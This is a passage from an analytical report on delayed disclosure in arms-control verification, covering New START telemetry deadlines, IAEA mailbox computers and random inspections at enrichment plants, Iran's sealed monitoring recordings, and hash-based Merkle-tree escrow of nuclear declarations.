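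The second example is *telemetry*, the measurements that a missile broadcasts during a test flight, such as its acceleration and the times its stages separate. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union required both sides to share telemetry from tests of their long-range missiles. The amended *Protocol on Telemetric Information* gave the testing side 65 days after the flight to hand over its recordings, the information needed to interpret them and a profile of the missile's acceleration.

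New START, the successor treaty signed in 2010, had a slower procedure. Each year, its Bilateral Consultative Commission made a decision covering launches from the previous calendar year. The treaty's telemetry annex, which the U.S. Department of Defense publishes, required each side to hand over its recordings within 60 days of that decision. An October 2015 amendment, published with the commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012), limited the commission's discussion to the first 120 days of the year.

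| | START | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Launches covered | All flight tests of long-range missiles | One per side for each year from 2011 to 2018 |
| Deadline | 65 days after the test | 60 days after the yearly decision |
| Longest delay | About two months | About 18 months |
| What a party could withhold | Data from the front section, in tests of retired missile types and up to two tests a year of one current type | All data from re-entry vehicles, which carry the warheads, and all data from launches it did not offer for exchange |

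On 19 April 2018, the Bilateral Consultative Commission settled on one 2017 launch per side in its *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs*. The recordings were due by 18 June, so they would have been between 5.5 and 17.5 months old by then, depending on the launch date.

The parties protected the most sensitive measurements by withholding them, and neither text presents the waiting period as a way to protect secrets. According to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty and Telemetry* (2010), telemetry was not needed to verify compliance with the treaty, and the two governments exchanged it to be more open with each other. That made the longer delay under New START tolerable. A Verifier that needed the recordings to detect violations would have had good reason to refuse an 18-month wait.

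New START expired on 5 February 2026. It had a ten-year term from February 2011 and could be extended by at most five years (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2020). The parties extended it by the full five years in 2021, but Russia suspended its participation in February 2023.

### Keeping the option to stop

Delay also gives the Prover bargaining power. Suppose it has ten batches of records and opens one a month, and the other side lifts a tenth of its sanctions each time. If the talks collapse after three months, the Prover has revealed three batches and still has seven to protect or trade. If it had opened everything on the first day, it would have had only a promise of sanctions relief in return.

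The Prover in Coe and Vaynman's model can similarly close itself to monitoring before it arms, which prevents the Verifier from starting a war while the Prover is still exposed. The model assumes that closing restores the odds of war to what they would have been without inspections. That is realistic if the Verifier has learned where the launchers are today, but not if it has learned how a weapon works. For lasting secrets, the option to stop is valuable only before disclosure, which escrow delays.

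This option puts the Verifier at risk, since it may be left with seven unopened commitments it cannot read. A Prover that chooses the order can also save the incriminating records for last, which is another reason to open the commitments in random order. The Verifier can also match its concessions to the disclosures, as in the example, so that neither side gives up much more than the other.

### When the Prover wants speed

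An honest Prover may lose more from waiting than from being observed. In Resolution 687, the Security Council made lifting sanctions on Iraq conditional on its disarmament, as the Arms Control Association notes. With such a rule, a state that has disarmed remains under sanctions until inspectors can confirm it. Suspicion can also grow in the meantime, as it did when American officials took Iraq's secrecy as a sign of guilt.

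Storage is a more ordinary burden. Boyer and colleagues calculated how long an enrichment plant would have to keep uranium cylinders on site for random inspections to have a reasonable chance of finding a false declaration. The holding time was 32 days with six inspections a year, 20 days with ten, and 14 days with 14. They thought operators would probably not tolerate the longest holding times and that 10 to 14 inspections a year would suit both sides. Escrowed data take up less room than uranium cylinders, but a Prover that stores its own records also benefits from an early check, because it can delete them sooner.

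A Prover that expects the records to clear it could ask for the right to open them early, but this right could weaken the protection for other Provers. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state will reveal any information it can if doing so would help it. If Provers with harmless records open them early, those that wait will look guilty, even if they are only protecting a legitimate secret. A Prover with such a secret may therefore prefer a fixed opening date that applies to everyone.

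## Sealed records in nuclear inspections: fuel plants and Iran

Nuclear inspectors were using seals and tamper-resistant equipment to store records for later checks long before Philippe and colleagues proposed a cryptographic escrow for North Korea. At some fuel plants, operators enter declarations in a sealed computer, and inspectors read them when they arrive unannounced. This scheme became a standard tool. In Iran, the IAEA's cameras kept recording for more than 15 months after the government stopped letting inspectors see the results. The recordings stayed in the country under seal, and the inspectors were left with almost nothing.

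### The mailbox

A uranium enrichment plant receives uranium in steel cylinders, raises the share of uranium-235 in part of it, and ships out the product and the depleted leftovers, called tails, in other cylinders. Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues (2010), in *Defining the Needs for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards*, put the yearly traffic of a fairly small plant at 234 cylinders of feed, 118 of product and 210 of tails. Inspectors who visit now and then can measure only the cylinders on site at the time.

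Gordon and Sanborn (1984), in *Approach to IAEA material-balance verification with intermittent inspection*, looked for a way to check this flow at the Portsmouth centrifuge plant in Ohio. The plant was going to ship all its product and tails to American sites that were closed to IAEA inspection, so inspectors could never check a cylinder that left before they saw it. In the scheme that grew out of their work, the operator records the contents of every cylinder in a "mailbox", a computer whose records the operator cannot alter afterwards, and keeps each cylinder on site for an agreed holding time. Inspectors arrive on random dates, read the mailbox and measure some of the cylinders.

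Suppose an operator has secretly emptied a cylinder and declared it full. When inspectors arrive, the operator cannot change the entry because it is already in the mailbox. The operator also cannot claim that the cylinder has left the plant, because the holding time has not run out.

Aronson and Gordon (2000), in *The "Mailbox" Computer System for the IAEA Verification Experiment on HEU Downblending*, give three conditions for this to work. All the cylinders must be available for selection. The operator must declare their contents before knowing which ones the inspectors will check. The operator must also have no chance to change a selected cylinder before the inspectors measure it. If these conditions hold, the inspectors can use the few cylinders they measure to draw conclusions about all the cylinders from a whole year, including those the plant processed while no inspector was there.

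A mailbox computer can be simple. The one the IAEA used in 1997 and 1998 was an ordinary desktop computer with no keyboard, in an aluminum case with IAEA seals. It was installed at an older enrichment plant at Portsmouth, where the United States was diluting highly enriched uranium that its weapons program no longer needed. Plant staff prepared their entries on another computer and carried them over on a floppy disk. When they switched the mailbox on, it displayed a prompt asking whether the user was an inspector. Staff had no keyboard to answer with, and after five seconds the computer would only copy the disk. It stamped every entry with the time on its own clock. Staff could not overwrite a mistake and had to add a correction that identified the original event by date and time. To retrieve the data, inspectors opened the seal over the keyboard socket, plugged in a keyboard and downloaded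 everything.

The mailbox therefore serves as a commitment without cryptography. The recording gap is a day or less, and the disclosure delay lasts until the next inspection. The delay exists because inspectors cannot be everywhere, not to protect the plant's secrets. Inspectors benefit because the operator does not know when it will end.

### Trading inspections for holding time

The operator wants short holding times and the IAEA wants few inspections, and these goals conflict. Boyer and colleagues worked out four combinations of holding time and number of inspections for a plant with a capacity of 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year, the usual measure of enrichment capacity. Each combination gives inspectors a 50 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a significant quantity of low-enriched uranium, defined as an amount containing 75 kg of uranium-235.

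| Inspections a year | Holding time | Inspections × days held | Length of each inspection | Inspection days a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32 days | 192 | 5 days | 30 |
| 10 | 20 days | 200 | 3 days | 30 |
| 14 | 14 days | 196 | 3 days | 42 |
| 18 | 11 days | 198 | 2 days | 36 |

The number in the third column stays close to 200, so the two sides can trade more frequent inspections for shorter holding times, nearly in proportion. If the IAEA visits twice as often, the plant can release its cylinders in about half the time.

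The reason is that a cylinder's chance of meeting an inspector depends on both numbers multiplied together. If a cylinder stays for 20 days and inspectors come on 10 random dates in the year, it will meet 10 × 20/365, or 0.55, inspections on average. Gordon and Sanborn's formula refines this figure. In simplified form, the probability of detection is

G × N × (days of exposure)/365,

where N is the number of inspections a year and G is the probability that the inspectors select a falsified cylinder if one is on site. The days of exposure are those on which the start of an inspection would lead to the inspectors finding at least one falsified cylinder. They include the holding time, the length of the inspection and some extra days if the operator has to falsify several cylinders in a row.

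A plant of this size fills a product cylinder about every three days. Each cylinder contains about 60 kg of uranium-235, so an operator has to falsify two to divert 75 kg. With six inspections a year, the exposure is 32 + 5 + 3 = 40 days, and 6 × 40/365 is 0.66. The inspectors then need a G of about 0.76 to reach a 50 percent chance of detection. They can raise G by measuring more cylinders on each visit. Boyer and colleagues mostly needed G values between 0.6 and 0.8.

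The routine at the time was 12 scheduled inspections a year, with each cylinder held for about 30 days. Together these covered 360 days of the year, so practically every cylinder was still on site when inspectors next came. With random inspections, many cylinders leave before an inspector comes, which is acceptable because the operator can't tell in advance which ones will. The drawback is that inspectors have to make more measurements on site with portable instruments, although the number of samples they send for laboratory analysis, which is slower and more expensive, hardly changes.

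### Production that nobody declares

Holding times don't help if the operator never records a cylinder in the mailbox. A plant could feed undeclared uranium into its centrifuges, collect the product and remove the cylinders before inspectors arrived. Inspectors can catch this only if they come while the undeclared cylinders are connected to the machines.

Boyer and colleagues considered an operator that has understated its plant's capacity by 20 percent and uses the hidden part to make 4.08 kg of extra uranium-235 a day in low-enriched uranium. It needs 75/4.08, or about 19, days to make a significant quantity. It will not do so during the two weeks of the annual inventory, when it knows that the inspectors will be there, so it has 351 days to choose from. A random inspection on one of these days misses the violation with probability 1 − 19/351, or 0.946. If there are r such inspections,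 at least one of them detects it with probability

1 − (1 − T/T₀)^r,

where T is 19 and T₀ is 351. With r = 13, all the inspections miss with probability 0.946^13, which is 0.485, so the chance of detection is about 51 percent. With 12 inspections it would be just under 49 percent.

At least 13 inspections are therefore needed for a 50 percent chance of detecting this operator, and a longer holding time cannot reduce that number. For this reason, Boyer and colleagues favored 14 inspections with a 14-day holding time, in addition to the annual inventory, even though six would be enough to check the declared cylinders. A more cautious operator that uses only 10 percent of the plant's capacity is easier to catch, because it has to keep undeclared cylinders connected for about 37 days, and seven inspections suffice. An operator that tries to make more material is also easier to catch. If it uses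 20 percent of the capacity to make two significant quantities, it also needs 37 days, and 13 inspections would detect it with a probability of 76 percent.

A 51 percent chance of detection is still modest. In the earlier deterrence example, which used invented payoffs, the Verifier had to find at least half of the violations for any threat to work, so a 51 percent chance would leave almost no room for delay. Real governments probably have more to lose from being caught than the example assumes, and extra low-enriched uranium would need further enrichment before it could be used in a bomb. The formula also assumes that the operator can't disconnect the undeclared cylinders after an inspection is announced and before the inspectors enter. Plants may take two hours to let inspectors in, so the proposal included cameras to cover that period.

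### From trials to continuous records

The IAEA tried the scheme for six months in 1993 at a Westinghouse fuel factory in South Carolina. *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification* describes how staff declared their uranium cylinders and finished fuel assemblies every day, and inspectors made eight surprise visits to check the declarations. In the Portsmouth experiment four years later, inspectors could also compare the mailbox records with data from two cameras and from scales under the cylinders that recorded a weight every half hour. By the time they started, only 3.7 of the original 13.2 tonnes of highly enriched uranium remained to check.

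The agency later included mailboxes and random inspections in its model approach for centrifuge plants, and a trial at Gronau in Germany succeeded, according to Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues. These trials showed that a working plant can keep up with the declarations and let inspectors in on short notice. They tested practicality with cooperative operators, so they provide little evidence of how well the scheme would work against an operator determined to cheat.

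Even a two-week holding time is a nuisance at the largest plants. A plant with a capacity of 9,000 tonnes of separative work would handle about 5,000 cylinders a year, according to figures from Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, and a 30-day holding time would keep more than 400 of them on site. Georges Besse II in southern France is nearly that big. It originally had monthly inspections, and the operator had to keep every cylinder until the next one. *The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis* (Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues, 2021) describes the system that replaced this arrangement in November 2020. The scales under the cylinders now send data every ten minutes to servers in the inspectorates' custody, and software checks whether the uranium going into the machines matches what comes out. If somebody connected an undeclared cylinder, its changing weight would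 upset the balance.

The plant no longer has to hold cylinders for the inspectors, and the IAEA has reduced its inspection effort there by 60 percent. Euratom has kept its own effort unchanged and maintains the system. Inspectors still make unannounced visits, partly to confirm that the data, which come through the operator's equipment, are genuine. Vial and colleagues, who include staff of both inspectorates, wrote after only a few months of operation. But the system had already had an informal test during the pandemic, when it could supply balances for long periods while travel restrictions kept inspectors away.

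The new system also shows that a Verifier can get a prompt but partial record. A direct feed from the scales could have revealed commercial secrets and details of the centrifuge technology, so the operator and the inspectorates agreed to limit the frequency of the scale data. Because the coarser data protects these secrets, the operator does not need a long disclosure delay.

### Iran's sealed recordings

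Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and more monitoring than its ordinary safeguards agreement requires. The IAEA installed cameras in workshops that made centrifuge parts, an instrument that continuously measured enrichment at the Natanz plant, and a flow meter at a heavy water plant. The United States left the agreement in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran began to abandon its commitments a year later, and in December 2020 it passed a law to press the United States to lift the sanctions faster. On 15 February 2021, Iran told the IAEA that the extra monitoring would end on 23 February.

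Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, flew to Tehran and reached a "temporary bilateral technical understanding" on 21 February. The equipment would keep recording for up to three months, and the recordings would stay in Iran under seal. Inspectors would lose access to them for the time being, but if Iran returned to the 2015 agreement, they could use the recordings to work out what had happened in the meantime.

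The published joint statement, reprinted in the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), gives no terms for releasing the recordings and refers to a technical annex that the two sides did not make public. *Iran, IAEA Reach Monitoring Agreement* (Davenport, 2021) reports that the terms come from a separate statement by Iran's atomic energy organization. Iran would hand over the data if the sanctions were lifted and erase it if they were not lifted within three months.

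The three months passed without a deal. On 24 May the two sides agreed to keep the equipment running and the data in storage until 24 June. Grossi wrote to Iran a week before that deadline to ask what would happen next, but he still had no answer on 25 June 2021, according to the IAEA's update that day. As far as the IAEA could tell, Iran did not carry out its threat to erase all the data. But the equipment needed servicing about every three months, and by early September the agency's lack of access to it was seriously undermining its ability to reconstruct events later.

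A new joint statement on 12 September allowed inspectors to service the equipment and replace its storage media. The used media would remain in Iran under both IAEA and Iranian seals. Inspectors did this work at all but one of the sites between 20 and 22 September, according to the IAEA's update of 26 September 2021.

The exception was a workshop at Karaj that made rotor tubes and bellows, two important centrifuge parts. An incident there in June had damaged the IAEA's equipment and destroyed some of the recordings. Iran turned inspectors away when they came to install new cameras on 26 September, and did not let them install any until December. The IAEA could not be sure that the workshop had made nothing in the meantime.

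### Continuity of knowledge

The sealed recordings were meant to preserve what the IAEA calls *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken record of what happened to the items it monitors. If inspectors count 1,000 rotor tubes in a workshop and then film everything the workshop makes and ships, they can work out a year later how many exist without trusting anybody's word. If the film has a gap, they can't calculate the total because they don't know how many tubes the workshop made during the gap. A new count doesn't solve the problem, because it covers only the tubes that the government shows them, and they would again have to prove that the government's declaration is complete.

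A short gap may be tolerable if inspectors can put an upper limit on what was made during it. If the workshop can make at most 50 tubes a week, four missing weeks leave no more than 200 tubes in doubt, while a missing year leaves up to 2,600. These numbers are invented, but the IAEA's judgments followed a similar pattern. After the loss at Karaj, it concluded that it could no longer recover full continuity of knowledge about rotor tubes and bellows, but thought it could still check whether Iran's future declarations were consistent with the remaining recordings and its other information.

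On 8 June 2022 Iran announced the removal of all IAEA equipment that went beyond its ordinary safeguards agreement, including 27 cameras. Inspectors began taking the cameras down the next day and stored them, with their recordings, under IAEA seals at the same sites. In its report of 9 June, the IAEA said it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the recordings stayed under seal and the cameras were back within three to four weeks. After a longer interruption, it said, it would need much stricter measures.

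In September 2025, the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concluded that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and would not be able to restore it.

Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement stayed in force, so inspectors kept visiting the enrichment plants and measuring the enriched uranium there until June 2025. If they missed a measurement, they could make it later, as long as Iran let them in and the uranium was where Iran said it was. But they could not later count centrifuges that a workshop might have made and sent elsewhere in 2022.

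### Whether Iran released any recordings

There is no sign that Iran released the recordings. The IAEA's 2025 report says the agency last verified centrifuge manufacturing in February 2021, although the cameras kept recording until June 2022. If inspectors had received usable recordings from those months, the date would probably be later. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) similarly says the agency does not know how many centrifuges Iran has because it has lacked access since February 2021. This evidence is indirect, but it is hard to reconcile with any important release.

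The fate of the recordings is unclear. The cameras that inspectors removed on 9 June 2022 had been at the Tehran Research Centre and two workshops in Isfahan, and the recordings were stored at those sites. During the war of June 2025, strikes hit a building at the Tehran center and a centrifuge workshop in Isfahan, according to the IAEA's analysis of satellite images. The strikes may have destroyed some of the recordings, and even a new agreement could not recover those.

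### Access after the attacks of 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the attacks before the fighting ended on 24 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

On 9 September in Cairo, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures for resuming inspections. On 20 November the IAEA's board passed a resolution calling for regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and the same day Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February.

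By November 2026 inspectors had returned to only one facility, the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which they last visited from 12 to 15 September. Iran told the IAEA that month that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the US president was publicly threatening further attacks on its nuclear sites, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran also complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear program, and asked for assurances that the agency would keep what it learned confidential. Iran said it would resume its obligations once legal and practical conditions allowed. The agency suggested "technical and gradual measures" for the inspectors' return.

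At a 19 November meeting of the IAEA's board, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). They said that, according to Grossi, no technical reason prevented inspectors from reaching the bombed sites, and that the inspectors had long been ready. They complained that the agency had lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half.

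The Western powers are right that inspectors could travel to the sites, but Iran objects to what an attacker might do with the information they bring back. Kim Jong Un raised the same objection to a list of his weapon sites, and two rounds of bombing have made it more credible in Iran's case. But a government that was moving uranium to a secret plant would give the same reason. The agency's last estimate of the stock, from June 2025, included 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade and subject to the one-month timeliness goal. In early 2026, the agency saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium.

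Iran's uranium and centrifuges are more worrying together than separately because a small secret plant would need both, and the IAEA can't account for either. In 2021, cameras recorded what inspectors could not yet see, but there are no longer escrowed records that could resolve the question later. The recording gap grows every month, so future inspectors will have to rely on whatever physical evidence is left.

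### Control over release

The two schemes had different terms for opening the sealed records. Both stored the records on the Prover's territory, so location does not explain why their results were so different.

| | Mailbox | Iran, 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided when inspectors could read the records | The inspectors | Iran |
| What triggered the release | The inspectors' arrival on a random date | The lifting of US sanctions, according to Iran |
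| How long the inspectors might wait | Usually weeks | No limit after the first deadlines passed |
| Interruptions in the recording | The rest of the plant's cylinders and measurements could help to fill a gap | About six months at Karaj; everywhere from June 2022 |

An inspector at a fuel plant needs the operator's cooperation to enter, but not a new political decision. If the operator refuses, it breaks a standing obligation on a known date, and the inspectors can report this at once. Iran, by contrast, described the monitoring under the 2015 agreement as voluntary and claimed the right to end it, so it was following its own announced terms when it withheld the recordings. The IAEA could call the consequences grave, but there was no agreed date on which Iran's refusal would become a violation.

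The trigger was poor because the IAEA could not bring it about. Only the United States could lift its sanctions, and it was not a party to the understanding. The recordings were also a bargaining chip for Iran, which it would have lost by releasing them early. A fuel plant operator has the opposite incentive because it wants to complete the checks so that it can ship the cylinders.

Frequent opening also limits how much data can be lost. With 14 inspections a year, the mailbox contains an average of less than four weeks of unread entries when inspectors arrive. If a fire destroyed it, they would lose those entries but could still measure the cylinders on site. In Iran, the unread recordings went back more than 15 months by June 2022, and there was no comparable stock of rotor tubes waiting for inspection. Seals can reveal that somebody has opened a box, but they cannot replace what was inside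 or make a government hand the box over. A second copy outside Iran would have protected the recordings from the incident at Karaj. Cryptography could in principle have kept that copy unreadable until the agreed time and prevented one party from controlling the decision to open it.

Design explains only part of the difference, though. The operators who tried the mailbox were working under agreements that their governments supported, while the IAEA negotiated with Iran in the last days before monitoring was due to stop, when the alternative was no recordings at all. Better terms may not have been available. If Iran and the United States had revived the 2015 agreement in the spring of 2022, before the cameras came down, inspectors could have compared more than a year of recordings with Iran's declarations, with a known gap at Karaj. The understanding gave diplomats time, but Iran could end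 it at any time, and the published terms set no penalty for doing so.

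## How a cryptographic escrow of declarations works

The IAEA depended on seals to show that nobody had altered the recordings in Iran. A Verifier with a hash can check for alterations without a seal, even if the Prover keeps the record. Philippe and colleagues used hashes to design a complete declaration that North Korea could hand over before talks began and then reveal one site at a time.

### What each side would gain

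Under earlier American plans, North Korea was to declare the location, type and status of every nuclear weapon, describe every facility that made, tested or stored weapons, and give figures on its nuclear material. Philippe and colleagues posted a first version of their alternative in September 2018, a few weeks before Pompeo made his request in Pyongyang.

The United States would receive only a hash, which it could not read, but North Korea would have to decide which sites to admit before learning what American intelligence knew. Without an escrow, North Korea could declare its sites in installments and adjust each one to what it had learned. If US officials let slip that they knew about a certain tunnel, North Korea could add it to the next installment and leave out the tunnels nobody had mentioned. *Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter in a 2005 study by the US National Academies, makes a similar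 point about Russian and American warheads. States that exchange detailed declarations early must decide at the outset whether to tell the truth, and a lie is easier to detect later.

The escrow would require North Korea to gather all its secrets in a single database. This would add one new risk, because foreign spies would want to steal the database and a hash would not prevent the theft.

### Committing to one site

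Suppose that one entry in the declaration reads "weapons storage, 40°10′ N, 126°30′ E, in use". North Korea adds two random numbers to this text and hashes everything together:

commitment = Hash(R_P, R_V, site data).

North Korea draws R_P itself and keeps it secret until it opens the entry. The inspectors supply R_V.

The secret number, R_P, prevents the United States from guessing entries. The map that Philippe and colleagues use has 151,200 possible locations. With ten types of facility and five kinds of status, there are about 7.6 million possible entries. Without R_P, a laptop could hash them all in seconds and look for a match. If R_P is a random 256-bit number, the United States would have to try up to 2^256 values of R_P for each entry.

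A longer secret number gives even stronger protection. In an example from the National Academies, a record contains 1,024 random bits and its hash has only 160. For any description of a weapon, true or false, about 2^864 random numbers would produce the same hash, so even a computer of unlimited power could not work out which description was real. Better computers will therefore not make the old hashes readable, which matters for weapon data that stay sensitive for decades.

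The inspectors' number, R_V, shows that the commitment is recent. If they draw R_V on 1 March and receive the hash on 3 March, North Korea must have computed the hash between those dates. R_V does not show that the data are current, because North Korea could have copied last year's data into the new commitment.

### One hash for many sites

If North Korea hashed its whole declaration in one piece, it would have to open everything at once. If it supplied a separate hash for each site, it could open them individually, but the United States could count them. A Merkle tree avoids both problems. With four sites, North Korea builds it in three steps:

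1. It makes a commitment to each site, which gives the hashes h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄. These are the *leaves* of the tree.
2. It hashes them in pairs: h₁₂ = Hash(h₁, h₂) and h₃₄ = Hash(h₃, h₄).
3. It hashes the two results together, which gives the *root*: Hash(h₁₂, h₃₄).

North Korea initially hands over only the root. To open site 4 later, it supplies the data for that site with both random numbers, plus h₃ and h₁₂. The United States computes h₄ from the data, h₃₄ from h₃ and h₄, and the root from h₁₂ and h₃₄. If the result matches the root it received, site 4 was in the original declaration. The United States learns nothing about the other three sites, because h₃ and h₁₂ are hashes of data it cannot guess.

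The proof grows slowly. Each time the number of sites doubles, North Korea has to supply only one more hash.

### A place in the tree for every location

With a simple tree like this, North Korea can prove that a certain valley is in its declaration, but it would have to open the entire declaration to prove that the valley is not in it. Philippe and colleagues solve this by giving every location in the country its own leaf.

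They lay a grid over the map from 37.5° to 43.5° north and from 124° to 131° east, with lines one minute of arc apart. This gives 420 columns and 360 rows, or 151,200 points, spaced about 1.9 km apart north to south and 1.4 km apart east to west. They write each point's column and row as nine-digit binary numbers and join them into an 18-digit key. For column 420 and row 360, the key is 110100100101101000. The key also gives the path through the tree to that point's leaf. Starting at the root, one turns left for each 0 and right for each 1.

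Philippe and colleagues expect North Korea to have between 100 and 200 relevant sites, so more than 99.8 percent of the points are empty. The leaf for an empty point contains a commitment to the statement that nothing is there. It needs a secret random number too. Otherwise all the empty leaves could have the same hash, and the United States would recognize that hash among those it received as proofs. It could even recognize whole regions without sites.

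To open one point, North Korea supplies the point's data and one neighboring hash for each of the 18 levels. At 256 bits (32 bytes) each, the hashes total 576 bytes, less than a short email. North Korea can open an empty point in the same way. Since each point has only one leaf, this proves that North Korea declared the point empty and did not list a base there under another entry, but it doesn't prove that the point is really empty.

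A grid with lines one second apart would have about 544 million points. For cases like this, Philippe and colleagues mention other cryptographic structures that do not require the Prover to store anything for the empty points.

### Levels of detail and later declarations

North Korea may be willing to admit that a base exists long before it will say what is inside. The entry for a site can therefore have two levels. The first contains the type of facility, the coordinates, the status and a hash of the second. The second gives the number of warheads and missiles and the amounts and composition of the uranium and plutonium. North Korea could open the first level in the spring and the second just before inspectors arrive in the autumn. The second level needs its own secret number, because a bunker's warhead count is even easier to guess than its location.

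Declarations also go out of date. Philippe and colleagues suggest that North Korea could make and sign a new one every period, with each signature also covering a hash of the previous signed commitment. If it later changed the January declaration, the altered version would no longer match the hash in February's. A Verifier that has kept every root would notice the substitution even without this chain, so the chain is more useful to a country that joins the agreement years later and can check the entire history against the latest commitment.

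### From the root to an inspection

Philippe and colleagues apply the escrow to a freeze, in which North Korea stops making nuclear material and weapon parts and puts its existing weapons into monitored storage. It also commits to the inventory at each site and promises not to move anything between sites, which satellites could help to check. The United States learns something different at each step:

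| Step | What the United States then knows | What it still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea hands over the root | North Korea can no longer change its declaration | Whether there is a declaration at all, since a string of random characters would look the same |
| It opens the first level for one site | The site was in the declaration from the start | Whether the description is true |
| It opens the inventory of that site | North Korea settled on these numbers before it knew when inspectors would come | Whether the numbers are true |
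| Inspectors count the weapons | The inventory of this site is correct | Whether the other inventories are |
| They find no errors at many randomly chosen sites | Most of the unopened inventories are probably correct | Whether North Korea left any sites out |

Only inspectors can check whether a statement is true, but the commitment makes each visit more informative. If North Korea could write a site's inventory after learning that inspectors were going there, a correct count would show only that it had prepared well for that visit. Since it wrote all the inventories in advance, a correct count at a randomly chosen site is also evidence that the other inventories are accurate.

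Suppose the declaration lists 150 sites and 15 of the inventories are false. Inspectors who visit 20 sites at random have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one false inventory, but if North Korea chooses the sites, it can make sure they find none. Philippe and colleagues acknowledge that the country might prefer to set the order of visits itself and start with sites that are less sensitive or that the United States already knows about.

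The grid is poorly suited to choosing sites at random, because only about one point in a thousand has anything on it. North Korea would also have to commit to a numbered list of its real sites, so that inspectors could pick from it at random. The length of the list would reveal the number of sites, but North Korea could hide that number by adding dummy entries, as the National Academies suggest for lists of warheads.

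### A challenge at a suspected site

Random inspections cannot find a base that North Korea never listed. Suppose satellite pictures show suspicious trucks at a mountain. The United States names the mountain's coordinates, which correspond to one key, and North Korea opens the leaf.

If the leaf contains a site, North Korea has declared it, and inspectors will visit when its turn comes. If the leaf records nothing at that location, North Korea must allow a special inspection to show that nothing forbidden is happening there. If inspectors find weapons, North Korea cannot claim that it was about to declare them, because it had already committed to a declaration that left them out. North Korea could also refuse to open the leaf, and the United States could not open it on its own.

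Philippe and colleagues argue that the risk of exposure would give North Korea an incentive to submit a complete declaration from the beginning. How strong this incentive is depends on the quality of American intelligence. The escrow can prove that a suspected base was left out of the declaration, but the suspicion has to come from another source, so nobody will challenge a base that no satellite or spy ever notices.

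A challenge may force North Korea to confirm a secret location earlier than it planned, but it also reveals which places the United States suspects. The parties would also need to agree on a quota of challenges, because otherwise the United States could challenge all 151,200 points.

A Verifier can partly protect its sources by asking about things it has known for years. William Moon, who used to manage American programs for securing Russian warheads, made this point by comparing challenges to the board game Battleship, in which each answer helps a player choose the next question (Brown, 2023, *Demonstrating a Warhead Tracking System*). Even old intelligence is useful in choosing challenges, and the challenger does not have to explain why it is asking.

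### Breaking a hash

An attacker can try to break an n-bit hash by trial and error in two ways. Finding a text that matches an existing hash takes about 2^n attempts. Finding any two texts that share a hash, called a *collision*, takes only about 2^(n/2) attempts, because it doesn't matter which hash they share. For a 256-bit hash, a collision takes about 2^128 attempts, or about ten trillion years on a computer that makes a billion billion attempts per second.

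Mathematical shortcuts are a more realistic danger. In 2005 the National Academies used the hash function SHA-1 as their example and wrote that experts had found no deficiency in it. By 2017 researchers had produced two different PDFs with the same SHA-1 hash. Philippe and colleagues point out that cryptographers had expected this for years.

A treaty partner that had committed to a declaration with SHA-1 in 2005 could not have rewritten it in 2017. To benefit from a collision, a cheat must prepare two declarations with the same hash before committing, and later reveal whichever is more convenient. Finding a second text that fits an old hash is much harder, so the parties would have had time to renew their commitments with a better hash function.

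Governments may also suspect each other's hash functions of having hidden weaknesses. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* proposes hashing everything with both the American function SHA-256 and the Russian function GOST R 34.11-94, then joining the two results. To cheat, a government would then need two different texts whose hashes match under both functions.

Joining the hashes protects against collisions but not necessarily against leaks, because if one of the functions revealed something about the data, the combined hash would too. Philippe and colleagues therefore refer to more elaborate combinations, which keep the data hidden and prevent substitution as long as one of the functions does both.

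### Keeping track of warheads

The idea is older than the North Korean proposal. In March 1990, while NATO and the Soviet bloc were negotiating limits on tanks, aircraft and other conventional weapons, the physicist Richard Garwin proposed that every battalion send the other side an encrypted list of its equipment each day. Inspectors would pick a battalion at random, have its list opened, and compare it with what they found (Garwin 1990, *Verification of Limits on Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE)*).

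If every tank had a numbered tag, inspectors could check a random sample instead of finding every tank. Suppose 10 percent of a battalion's equipment is missing from its list. The probability that 23 randomly chosen items are all on the list is then 0.9^23, or about 9 percent, so finding all 23 on the list is good evidence that less than 10 percent of the equipment is unlisted. The daily lists for 60,000 items would take up about six megabytes, which a personal computer could store in 1990.

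The National Academies proposed a similar list for nuclear warheads, recording each one's serial number, type, date of assembly, status and location. They worried that Russia and the United States would not exchange such details until they trusted each other, but needed the exchanges to build that trust. In the meantime, the two countries would lose the chance to confirm when each had assembled and dismantled its weapons. Escrowed lists would preserve this history until both were ready to share it.

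*Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) describes two uses for such a list. One is to prove where a warhead came from. A state that offers an old warhead for dismantling could open records from many years earlier to show that the warhead had been in its arsenal since then.

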